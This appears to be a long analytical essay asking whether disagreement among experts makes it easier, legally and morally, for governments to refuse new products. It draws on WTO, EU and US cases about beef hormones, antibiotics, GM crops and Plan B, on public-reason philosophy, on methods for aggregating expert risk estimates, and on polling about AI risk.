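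Before and after the message, researchers would ask participants what share of experts expect a catastrophe, how likely participants themselves think one is, and what the government should do. The policy question should distinguish refusing permission for a new system from withdrawing one that people already use, and should offer milder choices, such as a delay or compulsory testing. It should also record how many people are unsure. Showing some participants a competing message, and questioning everyone again some weeks later, would help to answer Kahan's criticism.

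To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.12², or roughly 1,090, people in each group. Four groups would require about 4,400. If the effect on policy were half the size of the effect on belief, the experiment would need four times as many people.

The effect of hearing that experts disagree is hard to predict because people start with different assumptions about what experts think. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone who assumes experts expect disaster may be reassured to hear that they are divided, while someone who assumes experts see no danger may be alarmed. These reactions could cancel out in the average, so researchers would have to analyse the two groups separately.

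The answer may also change over time. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and write that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Cultural cognition should therefore be a smaller obstacle than it is for climate change. But Field observed that online arguments about existential risk were already becoming tribal. Voters may come to choose their AI experts by party.

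### From a survey answer to a government's vote

If the public were evenly split over a ban, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would change the split to about 55–45. That could decide a referendum, but ministers seldom face one on a single product. They respond to how much voters care about an issue as well as to what voters prefer, and on AI the two differ widely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

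In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people had little confidence in either party to manage the technology, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with safety rules, without vetoing any products.

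European ministers were less likely to support GM crops if their voters were more worried about them. But these differences in worry between countries had lasted for years, and no experiment shows that reading a sentence about experts could create or remove them. Survey respondents can also support a ban without consequences for themselves, whereas a minister who blocks GM animal feed has to answer to livestock farmers.

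Officials also tend to hear from people with strong opinions. If Dixon's results apply to the opponents who filled Jairam Ramesh's hearings on Bt brinjal, those opponents were among the people least likely to change their minds if told that scientists agreed.

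## What do courts require of a government that rejects expert advice?

When a government refuses a product against expert advice, judges usually ask whether respectable science supports the refusal or, if not, whether the law allows a refusal for reasons other than safety. They seldom decide which scientists are right. A government can more easily defend a refusal on scientific grounds when experts disagree. If experts agree that the product is safe, the government has to answer them with equally good science or rely on another ground, which some laws do not provide.

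### Acting on a minority view

During the 1980s the European Community, later the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must base food safety measures on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body gave its decision in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

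The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment does not have to follow the majority of scientists. Governments usually rely on mainstream opinion, but they may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially if the danger is imminent and threatens life. The risk does not have to reach a minimum size, and the assessment only has to reasonably support the measure.

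The EU lost because its evidence did not do that. Most of the studies it submitted, including a report by its own scientific committees, concluded that five of the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, had found that such hormones could cause cancer, but had not studied the residues left in meat. Dr Lucier, a scientist who advised the WTO, put the risk at between zero and one in a million, but had done no research on those residues. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, partly because the United States and Canada had kept their own assessments confidential.

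The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The panel that first heard the case considered misuse a matter for risk management, not risk assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed, noting that the trade agreement never mentions risk management, and held that assessors may consider dangers in "the real world where people live and work and die". But the EU had not assessed how much misuse occurred or what harm it did. The only study that examined the problem systematically offered just a theoretical framework.

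So the EU could have won with a minority scientific opinion, but that opinion had to address hormone residues in beef. The Appellate Body overturned a finding that the ban discriminated against imports or was a disguised restriction on trade, so the EU's motives were not why it lost.

### How good does the minority's science have to be?

The EU commissioned new research and in 2003 passed a law that permanently banned beef produced with one of the hormones, oestradiol, and provisionally banned beef produced with the other five. The United States and Canada did not accept that the law complied with the 1998 ruling, and kept the trade sanctions they had imposed in response to the original ban. The EU challenged the sanctions, which led to the WTO's ruling in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008).

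This time a WTO panel had consulted six scientists and often sided with the majority of them. The Appellate Body ruled that it should not have sided with the majority in this way. A panel should first identify the science behind a ban and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The science may represent a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as "legitimate science according to the standards of the relevant scientific community". The panel then checks that the government's reasoning is coherent, that the evidence supports the government's conclusions and that those conclusions justify the ban. It may ask other scientists to help with these checks, but it may not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

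Under this test, the quality of a study matters more than the number of scientists who agree with it. A government that relied on Séralini's rat trial would probably fail the test because EFSA and others found its design inadequate, not because most toxicologists rejected its result. A government could more safely cite a sound study that most experts found unconvincing.

WTO rules also allow provisional measures when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment. The government must base the measures on the information available, seek more information and review them within a reasonable time. The EU relied on this rule for the five hormones. But the Appellate Body held that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient, because assessors can often estimate a risk even when scientists disagree about it. A government can take provisional measures if a qualified dissenter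 gives good reason to doubt that the existing evidence permits an objective assessment.

Suppose two toxicologists have reliable data on a pesticide. One estimates one extra cancer per million people, and the other estimates ten. A government could assess that risk and choose the higher figure. If one toxicologist instead showed that the laboratory tests could not measure exposure properly, the government might have grounds for a provisional ban.

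The hormone case included a dispute of this second kind. A 1994 study measured oestradiol with a method about 100 times as sensitive as the usual one, and found that children who had not reached puberty produced less of it than scientists had thought. Hormone residues in beef might therefore affect them more. One expert called the method a "quantum leap", while another said that nobody had validated it properly. The panel had dismissed the study because it was not part of a "critical mass" of new evidence that overturned the basic assumptions of earlier research. The Appellate Body rejected that standard as too strict and held that new evidence only has to cast doubt on whether the older evidence still allows an objective assessment.

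The Appellate Body did not decide whether either ban was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel had compromised its impartiality by appointing two experts with unsuitable institutional ties. The 2008 ruling therefore explains how a government could defend a minority view, but it is not an example of a successful defence.

### Delay instead of refusal

The EU's unofficial moratorium on GM crops raised a different problem, because there was no formal refusal. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and the EU denied that a moratorium existed. A panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, according to the official summary reproduced in University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The panel also found undue delay in the approval of 24 of the 27 products at issue.

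According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, the panel attributed the moratorium to five governments, the European Commission or both. It classified the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone approvals, not a safety measure, so the EU did not have to support it with a risk assessment. The EU had broken only the rule against undue delay. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* explains that the EU had to finish the outstanding procedures but did not have to approve the products.

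Governments that had banned products already approved by the EU fared worse. The panel ruled against all nine national bans because none rested on a proper risk assessment. The governments could not defend the bans as provisional measures either, because the panel saw no sign that the evidence was insufficient to assess the risks. Nobody appealed, according to the case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Two years later the Appellate Body loosened part of the panel's reasoning on insufficient evidence in the hormone case. It held that a government that wants more protection than international standards provide may need information that other assessors did not.

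A government must give scientific evidence for banning a product, but it may never have to give any for helping to delay a decision. EU governments voting on a GM crop in committee do not have to give scientific reasons for opposing it or abstaining. A company can sue the Commission for failing to act. Pioneer did so over 1507 maize and won in 2013, but it still had no licence several years later because the court could require the Commission only to continue the procedure, not to approve the crop.

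### Answering an official scientific committee

EU judges have set their own standard for departing from expert advice. In December 1998 EU ministers banned the use of four antibiotics to make livestock grow faster. Doctors also used these antibiotics to treat infections in people, and ministers feared that bacterial resistance would develop in animals and spread to humans. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) describes the resulting judgment, *Pfizer v Council*.

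After Denmark banned virginiamycin, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban. The committee added that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance spread from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study of live rats as evidence that resistance could spread to people, but the committee replied only that the study contained nothing new.

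The court dismissed Pfizer's case (Times Higher Education, 2002). Ministers could reject the committee's opinion, but they had to give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". They could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but they did not have to prove that the danger was real or wait until somebody fell ill. The judges refused to choose between the scientific views. The court added that the committee's members had no democratic mandate and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

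The judgment gives ministers less room to overrule scientists who say a product is safe than it first appears to. The committee had said that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk and that important data were missing, but it had not said that the product was safe in the long run. Ministers drew mainly on the committee's own analysis, together with studies linking antibiotic use in animals to resistance in people. The Commission would have found it much harder to reject 1507 maize in this way, because EFSA had repeatedly examined the objections and kept its favourable opinion.

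The judges were more flexible about procedure. They held that a standing committee of national officials could not replace independent scientists, partly because the committee did not publish its analysis. But they allowed ministers to act on the rat study without a proper scientific opinion on it, because ministers already knew enough to take the study into account. In a parallel case brought by another company, Alpharma, the court upheld a ban on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc although the Commission had not consulted the scientific committee about the drug's risks. Segnana approves of this balance because politicians are responsible for deciding which risks society should accept.

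### The same maize before the same court

The EU's 2003 regulation on GM food lets the Commission consider "other legitimate factors", which seems to allow it to refuse a crop without disputing the science. But the regulation does not list these factors, and the Commission has usually approved imports rather than test what the phrase covers. National governments had even less room to refuse a crop once the EU had approved it.

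The Italian farmer Giorgio Fidenato tested their powers. AgNavigator's *GM case* (2017) describes how Italy asked the Commission in 2013 for an emergency ban on growing MON810, an insect-resistant maize that EU farmers were allowed to plant. Italy cited new studies by two Italian research institutes. After EFSA reviewed the request, the Commission concluded that no new evidence supported a ban. Italy banned the maize anyway. Fidenato and others planted it in 2014 and faced prosecution.

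EU law contained two possible standards. The precautionary principle in the general food law allows provisional measures while the science is uncertain. The GM food regulation allows emergency measures only if it is "evident" that an approved product is likely to pose a serious risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) applied the stricter standard and held that the precautionary principle alone could not justify the ban. According to *Emergency Measures Against GMOs*, this confirmed the court's strict reading in a 2011 case involving Monsanto. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) attributes the result to the division of powers, because once the EU has authorised a crop, its rules limit what a national government can do about the risks.

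Disagreement among scientists may even weaken a government's case under this standard. If two Italian institutes see a danger and EFSA does not, it is hard to call the danger evident. Uncertainty counts against the company before a product is approved, but afterward it counts against a government seeking an emergency ban.

By the time of that ruling, Italy had a different legal basis for banning the maize. The 2015 opt-out directive lets a government restrict the growing of a GM crop for reasons that include environmental policy, land use, town planning, farm policy, economic and social effects, and keeping GM material out of other products. The government may also cite public policy, but not as its only reason. None of these reasons may conflict with EFSA's environmental risk assessment. A government could therefore ban a maize to protect the market for its organic farmers, but not because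 of a danger to butterflies if EFSA had found otherwise.

A government may not need to give any reason. It can ask the European Commission to remove its territory from a crop's licence, and if the company does not object within 30 days, the change takes effect immediately (Adnkronos, *Agriculture*). Italy used a version of this procedure for crops that already had a licence. A Commission decision of March 2016 put the Italian ban into effect (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

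Fidenato also challenged that ban, after Italian authorities fined him €50,000 in total and ordered him to destroy his crop, but he lost on 5 February 2026. The objections to the opt-out included the free movement of goods, proportionality and discrimination, according to the EU fundamental rights agency's record of the case, *CJEU Joined Cases C-364/24 and C-393/24 / Judgment* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU court legitimises Italia ban on cultivation of GM maize* reports that the judges found the procedure lawful and held that a government did not have to justify a ban the company had not objected to. Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, sees this as a move away from a system centred on science.

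Italy could not ban MON810 by claiming an emergency on weak evidence, but it could use the opt-out to ban the crop without making any claim about safety. The opt-out covers only cultivation, so a government cannot use it to keep out GM animal feed.

Governments that rely on values also have to show that values were their real reason. Poland had banned the sale of GM seed, and in *Commission v Poland* (2009) it defended the ban on ethical and religious grounds. The Court of Justice ruled against Poland because the government, which had earlier relied largely on health and environmental arguments, had not shown that ethics and religion were the law's true purpose. The court did not decide whether such grounds could ever justify a ban.

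### A minister overrules the FDA

American ministers have less freedom to refuse a medicine for moral or political reasons, because the law requires the FDA to judge safety and effectiveness. In December 2011 the agency was ready to let people of any age buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed with the agency's scientists that girls could use it safely without a doctor's help. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse, saying that the company had not supplied enough data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some of them only 11.

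In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), the federal judge Edward Korman called Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius's decision to overrule the FDA on the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". Few 11-year-olds were likely to use the drug, and the FDA had not required data on users that young before allowing other medicines to be sold without a prescription. Korman ordered the agency to make this type of emergency contraceptive available without a prescription or age limit within 30 days. The government appealed but dropped most of its opposition, and in June the FDA removed the restrictions on Plan B One-Step.

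Sebelius had given a scientific reason, so the judge asked whether it was good enough to outweigh the agency's assessment, not whether she had mentioned safety. The EU court had done much the same in *Pfizer*. Fewer scientists supported Sebelius than had supported the EU's ministers, whose own committee had acknowledged that important data were missing.

Her position would have been stronger if the FDA's scientists had disagreed about young girls. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a dispute over the environmental effects of a dam, the US Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge finds the other experts more persuasive. However, a single trial judge decided *Tummino*, and no higher court ruled on whether the decision was correct.

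### Where the pattern fails

Mexico tried both kinds of defence. In February 2023 it banned GM maize in tortillas and dough and told its agencies to phase it out of other foods and animal feed. The United States complained under its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Mexico argued that other countries' safety assessments did not settle the matter because its people ate unusually large amounts of lightly processed maize. It also appealed to Indigenous rights, public morals and the protection of native maize.

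In December 2024 a trade panel ruled for the United States on all seven of its claims, finding that Mexico had not based its measures on a suitable risk assessment and that its other arguments did not excuse them. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were sincere and suggested addressing them through a proper assessment. The measures failed even though Mexico was open about the values behind them, because the trade agreement gave those values less weight than the EU's opt-out directive does.

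| Case | What the experts advised | Government's main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones (1998) | Most studies found five hormones safe if used properly | Safety | Ban unlawful |
| *Pfizer* (2002) | No immediate risk, but data missing | Safety | Ban upheld |
| National GM bans (2006) | EU scientific committees had cleared the products | Safety | Bans unlawful |
| *Tummino* (2013) | FDA scientists supported sale without a prescription | Missing safety data | Refusal overturned |
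| *Fidenato* (2017) | The official review found no new evidence of harm, despite two institutes' studies | Emergency safety measure | Precaution alone insufficient |
| Mexican maize (2024) | No suitable risk assessment supported the measures | Safety, culture and Indigenous rights | Measures unlawful |
| *Fidenato* (2026) | Not at issue | None required | Ban upheld |

In *Pfizer*, the only case in the table in which a government successfully defended a refusal on safety grounds, the government's scientific advisers had admitted to a serious gap in the evidence. The 2017 ruling is the clearest exception to the idea that expert disagreement helps a government, because EU law required the danger to be evident. The Philippine Court of Appeals gave disagreement the most weight, blocking two GM crops itself partly because experts had reached no consensus.

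These cases are not a representative sample, because companies and foreign governments sue when they expect to win and may not challenge the best-supported bans. The cases are therefore better evidence of what courts require than of how often governments meet those requirements.

Under these rulings, credible scientific disagreement makes a safety-based refusal easier to defend, so a government that wants to refuse a product has a reason to look for qualified dissenters. Italy's use of studies from its own institutes is consistent with this, although the studies may also have persuaded ministers. A government has less need of dissenting scientists when it can refuse on other grounds, as it can under the opt-out.

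Losing in court does not always end a restriction. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and settled with the United States by agreeing to import more beef produced without the hormones. Mexico withdrew its restrictions on GM maize in February 2025 but amended its constitution the next month to ban farmers from planting the crop.

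## Is a veto more legitimate when experts disagree?

Political philosophers call a policy legitimate if people ought to respect it even when they would have chosen a different one. A court can uphold a government's decision that is not legitimate in this sense. Christiansen, Jonch-Clausen and Kappel (2017), in *Does Controversial Science Call For Public Participation?*, point out that even a popular ban can lack legitimacy, for example if the government won support for it by deceit. Philosophers have given at least four answers to whether disagreement among experts makes a veto more legitimate.

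### Agreed facts bind officials, but disputed ones leave a choice

The argument that disagreement makes a veto more legitimate begins with the American philosopher John Rawls. A ban forces even people who oppose it to do without something. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that governments should justify such force with reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept, which philosophers call public reasons. These include protecting public health but not the doctrine of one church. The idea assumes that people will disagree about morality and politics even when they reason well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. On matters of fact, Rawls allowed appeals to common sense and to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial".

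Suppose toxicologists agree that a GM maize is safe to eat, and a minister bans it as poisonous. The minister is restricting farmers and shoppers because of a claim they have good reason to think is false. If the toxicologists are divided, the minister no longer contradicts established facts. Somebody has to choose which risk to run, and an elected government has a better claim to make that choice than a committee of scientists.

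Most citizens cannot check the toxicology, so the argument works only if they can tell whether the experts agree. Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a secondary education and web access can do this by looking for reviews of the published research, surveys of specialists and reports by scientific academies. Anderson tried it for climate change, starting with the first results of a web search, and soon found all three.

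Taken literally, however, Rawls's rule undermines the argument. If officials may rely only on uncontroversial science, then when toxicologists disagree, officials can't rely on the claim that the maize is dangerous or on the claim that it is safe. In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, Klemens Kappel defends a strict version of the rule, under which a factual claim can justify a policy if and only if the relevant experts agree on it. A government that banned the maize as dangerous would break this rule whether the experts were divided or agreed that it was safe.

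Dahlquist and Kugelberg (2021) argue in *Public justification and expert disagreement over non-pharmaceutical interventions for the COVID-19 pandemic* that the strict rule would forbid a great deal. When European governments closed schools and banned large gatherings in early 2020, scientists had not agreed that these measures would work, so the rule would make all of them illegitimate. Yet such measures averted about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early summer, according to models. An exception for emergencies would not solve the problem, because experts also disagree about drug laws and obesity, and may never reach a consensus however long governments wait.

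Dahlquist and Kugelberg propose a weaker rule, which they call the negative consensus view. Officials may rely on a factual claim if properly conducted research gives it some support and specialists do not agree that it is false. Early in the pandemic, for example, New York began disinfecting its subway, at a reported cost of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2020. Laboratory studies had detected coronaviruses on objects up to a week after researchers put large amounts there. Later studies found no viable virus in realistic conditions. Under this rule, the cleaning was permissible when it began, even though it probably did little good, but it would stop being justified once specialists agreed that surfaces contributed little to transmission.

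*Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism* (Bellolio, 2019) suggests a similar test that excludes only claims that deny established facts. The theories of Stephen Jay Gould and E. O. Wilson would pass even if most of their fellow biologists rejected them, but the belief that the Earth is a few thousand years old would fail.

Under these weaker rules, a government may refuse a product as dangerous while experts are divided, but not once they agree that it is safe. While experts are divided, the government may also approve the product and cite those who consider it safe, so the rules leave the choice to politicians.

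Some defenders of the strict rule reply that experts need to agree only on basic claims, such as that the virus causes a dangerous disease. Dahlquist and Kugelberg object that a government cannot decide from this claim alone whether to close schools or disinfect trains. Similarly, most experts agree that AI can do serious harm, but this does not show that any particular model is too dangerous to release.

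### Experts never decide how much risk to accept

On another view, expert agreement does not affect whether a veto is legitimate. Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, borrows an example from the philosopher James Altham. A ship's captain knows where the rocks are, but this does not give the captain the right to choose the destination. Toxicologists can estimate that a pesticide will cause one extra case of cancer per million people. The people who run that risk and the politicians they elect should decide whether cheaper apples are worth it, however many toxicologists agree on the figure.

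The philosopher Heather Douglas is known for work on inductive risk, the problem of how much proof to require. Her *Science, Values, and Citizens* describes science as a continuing process of discovery and criticism rather than a simple store of facts. If so, an expert consensus that a product is safe already includes a decision by unelected experts about how much proof to require.

In *Examining the Experts*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk rejects the traditional division of labour in which experts supply neutral facts and citizens supply values. In a later book, quoted in *Defusing the Democracy Defense*, Pamuk warns that scientists' values may "end up preempting or circumscribing democratic deliberation". A minister who overrides a consensus may therefore be rejecting the scientists' values rather than their evidence.

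Lane gives an example from the pandemic. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, said in 2023 that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and "zero value" to whether their advice ruined the economy or kept children out of school. Experts who shared those priorities could have agreed on a policy that most citizens would have rejected after weighing its harms.

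But politicians need to know what a risk is before they can decide whether to accept it. If specialists agree that a GM maize is no riskier than ordinary maize, there is no added risk for a minister to find unacceptable. A minister who still calls the risk too high is using a different estimate and presenting it as a value judgement. Lane makes the related point about the ship that people often work out where they want to go by learning which routes are possible and how dangerous they are, so expert knowledge affects the choice of destination too.

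Pamuk's supporters could answer that "no riskier" only means that scientists found no difference in tests they considered good enough. That is a fair reply, and a government may reasonably ask for a longer feeding trial. But it should say that it is demanding more proof, and explain why it does not demand as much for new conventional foods. Elected officials have the authority to decide even when experts agree, but that agreement limits the reasons they can honestly give.

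According to *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis*, Pamuk also suggests that expert committees publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. Ministers and voters could then see whether the members disagreed about the evidence or about how much proof to require.

### The reason matters more than the number of experts

Suppose two governments ban the same insect-resistant maize. One says the maize would poison people, and the other says its pollen would reach organic fields and organic farmers would lose their customers. The consensus on food safety contradicts the first government's claim but has no bearing on the second's. On this view, a ban's legitimacy depends on whether citizens can share the government's reason and whether the facts support it.

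Christiansen and colleagues apply this approach to three common objections to GM crops. The claim that the crops are dangerous to eat is a suitable kind of reason, but the evidence does not support it. The claim that they are unnatural and therefore wrong is not a public reason in Rawls's sense, because many reasonable people do not share the belief behind it. The fear that a few companies will control the food supply is a public reason, and they consider it entirely reasonable. But they think it is a poor argument for a complete ban, because monopoly depends on patent and competition law and can arise with conventional seeds too.

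The philosophers Robert Streiffer and Thomas Hedemann argued in 2005 that governments should take into account the objection that GM crops are unnatural, because it belongs to some citizens' reasonable views of the world. They favoured allowing GM food with compulsory labels. Christiansen and colleagues reply that a follower of Rawls would set aside both the belief that GM crops are wrong and the belief that they are not, because both are disputed, and would decide on shared grounds such as harm and liberty.

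Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, also philosophers, let citizens argue from any reason, including a religious one. But they hold that people should be free by default and that a law restricting them is legitimate only if everyone has some reason to accept it. A ban on genetic engineering based only on its being unnatural would fail, since many people see nothing wrong with it. Christiansen and colleagues note the strange consequence that Monsanto could probably sell its weedkiller-tolerant maize, but a government could not spend tax money on developing golden rice, because collecting taxes is also coercive.

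Judging vetoes by their reasons gives governments an incentive to invent better reasons. A minister who wants to keep out GM crops to win votes can talk about organic markets instead of claiming that the crops are poisonous. *Understanding Civility* describes a similar problem, in which a policymaker picks sound studies for partisan reasons and ignores equally sound ones that point the other way. Citizens who see only the official explanation may be unable to detect either practice.

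Citizens can, however, compare the government's explanation for a ban with what it does. A government worried about weeds that resist weedkillers should also restrict conventionally bred crops that cause them. The EU's 2026 gene-editing law is only partly consistent, because it cites resistant weeds as a reason for stricter rules but applies those rules only to plants made with the new techniques. Citizens can also ask whether a milder measure, such as a wider gap between fields, would solve the problem, and whether the government would lift the ban if the problem disappeared.

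A ban meant to protect organic farming still relies on evidence that the pollen travels far enough to matter and that buyers would reject the organic crop. For Dahlquist and Kugelberg, a policy is legitimate only if its costs are proportionate, citizens can share its values and its factual claims pass their test. Expert disagreement therefore matters when it concerns facts the government relies on, so a dispute among agricultural economists could affect the legitimacy of this ban, while a dispute among toxicologists could not.

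### Disagreement can support approval too

If half the specialists think a pesticide is safe and half think it is dangerous, their disagreement counts equally against confident approval and confident refusal. Refusal also harms people, such as farmers who lose their crops or, with a medicine, patients who go untreated. On this view, officials should treat wrongly approving and wrongly refusing as equally serious mistakes unless one would be much worse or impossible to undo.

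Anderson advises ordinary citizens to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. Officials cannot do so without taking a side, because a product that needs approval is in effect refused while they wait.

An invented example shows why it matters whether a harm can be undone. Suppose a new pesticide has a 95% chance of bringing €1 million of benefits a year and a 5% chance of doing €4 million of damage a year. A study will show within a year which it is. If the damage stops when sales stop, approving the pesticide at once brings an average gain of €0.75 million over that year (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4). If the chemical stays in the groundwater and does that damage every year for 25 years, immediate approval brings an average loss of €4.05 million (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100). Experts could be equally divided in both cases, but waiting for the study makes sense only in the second.

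Waldman, a law professor, argues that technology policy needs "abundant precaution" because complex systems have uncertainties that nobody can resolve, and suggests environmental policy as a model. The example supports only part of this argument. Waiting for the study makes sense because it will settle the question. If no research could reduce the uncertainty, a delay would bring no new information and have no obvious end.

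An exception for grave harm could also give a veto to whoever imagines the worst disaster, because someone with a doctorate can describe an irreversible catastrophe for almost any new product. Refusal can do permanent harm too. For example, a child who goes blind from vitamin A deficiency will not regain their sight if a court later permits golden rice.

These problems make the exception harder to use but don't justify abandoning it. Officials can require some research evidence that the feared catastrophe is possible, and require that specialists do not agree in dismissing it, as under the negative consensus view. They can count the permanent losses from both approval and refusal. They can also make a refusal expire on a set date unless they renew it, though India's moratorium on Bt brinjal had no such date.

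### One panel, three different risks

Officials weighing a possible catastrophe need to know how likely it is, but a divided panel gives them different estimates. Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that a new technology causes a catastrophe, and 60 say 0.1%, 30 say 5% and 10 say 30%.

The median, or middle estimate, is 0.1%. The average is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 4.6%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds for the three groups are about 0.001, 0.053 and 0.43. The geometric mean of all 100 odds is 0.001^0.6 × 0.053^0.3 × 0.43^0.1, or about 0.006, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%.

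Whether a veto looks justified can depend on which of these figures officials use. If wrongly permitting the technology would be 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, officials should block it when the risk is above 1%. Of the three figures, only the average is above that limit.

| How many times worse it is to permit wrongly than to block wrongly | Block if the risk is above | Using the median (0.1%) | Using the geometric mean of odds (0.6%) | Using the average (4.6%) |
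|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| 99 | 1% | Permit | Permit | Block |
| 199 | 0.5% | Permit | Block | Block |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | Block | Block | Block |

The average is right if one expert has the correct figure and each is equally likely to be that expert. But the ten most worried experts account for about two-thirds of it, so it depends heavily on who sits on the panel. The median is harder to manipulate and gives the same result as a majority vote on whether the risk exceeds the limit. But it would stay at 0.1% even if the ten most worried experts raised their estimates from 30% to 99%.

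The geometric mean of odds takes account of every estimate, but it is sensitive to differences between very small numbers. If the 60 optimists changed their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average would fall only from 4.6% to 4.5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.6% to 0.04%. Yet no expert could have much evidence for preferring 0.1% to 0.001%, or the reverse.

Both sides could also describe the panel truthfully and leave opposite impressions. Supporters could say that most experts put the risk at one in a thousand, and opponents could say that the average estimate is nearly one in 20. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* warns that treating a majority as a consensus can hide significant disagreement. Here it would hide 40 experts who put the risk at no less than 50 times the majority's estimate.

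Choosing a method means deciding how much weight to give an alarmed minority, which is partly a value judgement, as Douglas and Pamuk would expect. An official who sees the estimates first can pick the method that supports a decision already made. A veto would be easier to defend if the government had announced its method and limit before asking the experts, and then published all 100 estimates.

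### Telling real dissent from the manufactured kind

If expert disagreement can make a refusal legitimate, people who want a refusal have a reason to create disagreement. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a handful of scientists obscured the truth on subjects from tobacco smoke to global warming. Anderson cites the book to show that fossil-fuel industries fund much climate change denial. Those campaigns aimed to prevent regulation, but a rival company or a campaign group could use the same methods to keep a product off the market.

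Anderson suggests three things that citizens can check without understanding the science. The first is expertise, which is greatest among people who publish research in the field and whose work other specialists use. The second is honesty, and warning signs include being paid by someone with a stake in the answer, using data selectively and misquoting opponents. The third is whether the dissenters submit their claims to other experts and respond to criticism.

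The "Oregon Petition" against the scientific consensus on global warming did badly on the first two. By 2008 it had a claimed 31,072 signatories, but only about 1,400 of them said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of these people and found only one active climate researcher. Six said they would no longer sign. The organisers had sent out the petition with a report designed to look like an article in a leading scientific journal, including a false volume number.

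Readers who can't check the evidence in a dispute can also learn something from how each side responds to criticism. In the late 1990s, climate scientists published a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years that showed a steep recent rise. After critics found fault with it, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the main result. One of the original scientists corrected the errors and published new work with better data, while the critics went on alleging fraud.

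None of these signs proves that a dissenter is wrong, since a scientist paid by a company may have excellent data. People also apply the tests unevenly. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values judged them trustworthy experts, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called it a low risk, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second judged them trustworthy experts.

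People may also suspect bad faith where there is none. In a 2015 study that Sandman describes in *Expert Disagreement*, most participants blamed disagreement among experts on incompetence or bias. Only the most educated and cognitively able group gave the difficulty of the subject as the main reason.

Expert agreement can be misleading too. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, the philosopher Solomon thinks that ordinary people should examine how experts reached it. Sandman becomes suspicious when experts demonise dissenters or talk more about how many experts agree than about the evidence. He also recommends checking which view is gaining support among younger researchers, because older ones may be slow to change their minds.

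Anderson's tests are most useful when one side fails them. When respected scientists on both sides pass, the tests show that the disagreement is real but not who is right. The political theorist Melissa Lane argues in *When the Experts Are Uncertain* (2013) that citizens then have to judge the experts' claims as well as their credentials. In her later lecture she gives the example of Socrates, who was not a general but questioned two Athenian generals about courage until neither could defend his answers. She also cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts attached to one big idea made worse predictions than those who drew on many, a difference that listeners can learn to recognise.

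This kind of questioning takes time, so Lane suggests deliberative polls, in which a random group of citizens hears balanced evidence and discusses it. In Denmark's similar consensus conferences, a panel of ordinary people questions experts about a new technology over three or four days and then writes recommendations for parliament. Christiansen and colleagues doubt that a decision needs such a conference to be legitimate, because parliaments decide other disputed questions without one and a small panel may not represent the public. But a conference could show whether people who have heard both sides want the technology refused.

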